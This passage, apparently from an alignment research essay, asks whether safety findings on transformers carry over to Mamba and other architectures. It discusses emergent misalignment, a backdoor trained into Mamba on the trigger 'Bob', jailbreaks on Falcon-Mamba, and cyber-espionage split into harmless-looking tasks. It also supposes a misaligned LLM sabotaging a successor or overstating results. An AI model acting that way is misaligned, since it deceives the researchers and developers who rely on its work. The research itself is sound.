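When a feature's true strength s is 4 and the penalty weight λ is 1, the autoencoder outputs 3.5. The later JumpReLU autoencoder penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength, and leaves any value above a threshold unchanged. The calculation doesn't depend on where the activations came from, so autoencoders trained on Mamba's activations should underestimate feature strength too, and JumpReLU should help there as well.

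Alex Cloud, an alignment researcher, recommends a similar attitude, that future AI may look very different but good ideas are universal. He calls this mindset flawed but helpful for choosing projects. It works well for ideas like the remedy for shrinkage but less well for chain-of-thought research, which Hua gives as the clearest example of work that would transfer poorly, because a new system might not write out its reasoning.

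#### Systems that generalise differently

More fundamentally, Hua worries that a different system may generalise from its training in a different way, so an experiment could run without difficulty and still give a misleading answer. Suppose LLMs that flatter users in a short test also flatter them in long conversations. Another kind of system might pass the test but still flatter users in long conversations, because the two behaviours had separate causes. To find out, researchers would have to compare test scores with behaviour in realistic use for each new kind of system.

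Deliberately flawed models have the same weakness. When researchers train a flaw into an LLM, they can't be sure that it resembles a flaw that would arise by accident, and the resemblance could be weaker or stronger in another system. A system that recognised tests more reliably would make both problems harder.

Existing alignment methods could fail even if AI systems remain transformers, because a transformer might generalise in unexpected ways as it becomes more capable. *Returning to ARC* points out that researchers have only very crude tools to control how models generalise, and guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That guess is about increasing capability, and a new architecture would add to the uncertainty.

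### Emergent misalignment outside transformers

Emergent misalignment would be a good test of whether different architectures generalise alike. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, and the model then misbehaves on unrelated prompts. If Mamba also did this after the same training, that would be evidence that an important behavioural finding isn't specific to transformers.

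A limited literature search found no replication of the effect in Mamba, another recurrent model or a diffusion model, although one may exist. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, which have different makers and training data but are all transformers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write that earlier studies had shown the effect across a wide range of model families, but different families can share an architecture, as the comparison of Llama and Qwen showed.

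The closest results in recurrent models concern behaviours other than emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to give false answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that jailbreaks work on Falcon-Mamba. Both results show that recurrent models can have some of the same flaws as transformers. But Paulo and colleagues trained the behaviour directly, whereas emergent misalignment is interesting because it spreads to prompts the training didn't cover.

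Explanations of emergent misalignment make different predictions about Mamba. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use a model's activations on particular prompts before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterward. If the outcome depends mainly on what a model learned before fine-tuning, a Mamba model should behave similarly to a transformer trained on the same text. The analysis needs only activations, so researchers could repeat it on Mamba without changing the method.

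*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares attention heads in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, and finds that activations from three shared head locations can partly substitute for one another across those models. Mamba has no attention heads. If a Mamba model fine-tuned on such data also became misaligned, these heads might be only the transformer's implementation of a more general mechanism, and researchers would have to find what implements it in Mamba.

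The effect isn't entirely robust even in transformers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little further training made models aligned again. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. A replication in Mamba that used different data could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to architecture.

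Researchers could start with Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, the closely matched pair that Paulo and colleagues compared, if both models are capable enough to show the effect. They would fine-tune both on the same narrow dataset, with responses of similar length, and compare the increase in misaligned answers:

difference = (Mamba after − Mamba before) − (BTLM after − BTLM before)

Suppose misaligned answers rise from 4% to 24% in Mamba and from 6% to 30% in BTLM. The increases are 20 and 24 points, so the increase is 4 points smaller in Mamba. With 1,000 independent answers behind each percentage, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so it could be due to chance. Variation between fine-tuning runs would add to the uncertainty, so the researchers would need several runs of each model.

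Two architectures with the same overall rate of misalignment could also misbehave in different ways, with one becoming more deceptive and the other more hostile. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open-weight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. They also warn that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. This would affect a comparison of Mamba and BTLM if fine-tuning damaged Mamba's ability to write coherent answers more than BTLM's.

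### Using current models to align their successors

LLM alignment research could also help with a different kind of system if LLMs take part in building it. Hua calls this indirect transfer. The LLM would contribute research, code and judgements about the new system, so the two systems wouldn't need to have similar features or circuits. A misaligned LLM might sabotage that work or steer the new system towards the LLM's own goals, while an aligned one could help researchers understand a system they had never studied.

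*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives an optimistic version of this argument. AI systems about as capable as people could do far more alignment research in a few months than the field has done so far. They wouldn't have to align a vastly superhuman system immediately, and might start by building a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust. They might use much the same method that worked on them, training the successor on difficult instructions and relying on it to generalise well.

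That recipe is most doubtful when the architecture or training method changes, because the successor may generalise differently from the model that helped build it. If each new generation has a 95% chance of staying aligned, provided the previous one was aligned, the chance that ten in a row stay aligned is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one of those ten steps introduces a very different kind of system with only a 70% chance, the total falls to about 44%. Better research by earlier generations could raise the later chances, so the real figure needn't fall this quickly.

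Hua points out that an LLM must not only avoid sabotage but also try its best on questions where people can't easily check the answer, and must not claim success too confidently. If an LLM reported that a probe for deception worked on a new architecture, people would need to know whether it had tested the probe on unfamiliar examples or only on the probe's training examples. Research on making LLMs honest about uncertain results would therefore be useful even if the next system had nothing in common with a transformer.

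Aligning each LLM might not be enough either. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* describes a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers divided their work into small, seemingly harmless tasks, which Claude carried out without seeing the overall purpose. A company could similarly build a dangerous successor by asking aligned models to improve one layer or one training script at a time.

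More helpful LLMs could also speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to align. Some sceptics argue that LLMs may be fairly easy to align because they learn to imitate people, and that their successors may lack this advantage. On this view, an aligned LLM would face the same pressure to build more capable systems quickly that human developers face now, and might be no better at resisting it. Optimists reply that an aligned LLM would refuse to build a successor it considered unsafe. But this would work only if developers accepted the refusal, and a competitor could use a model that didn't refuse.
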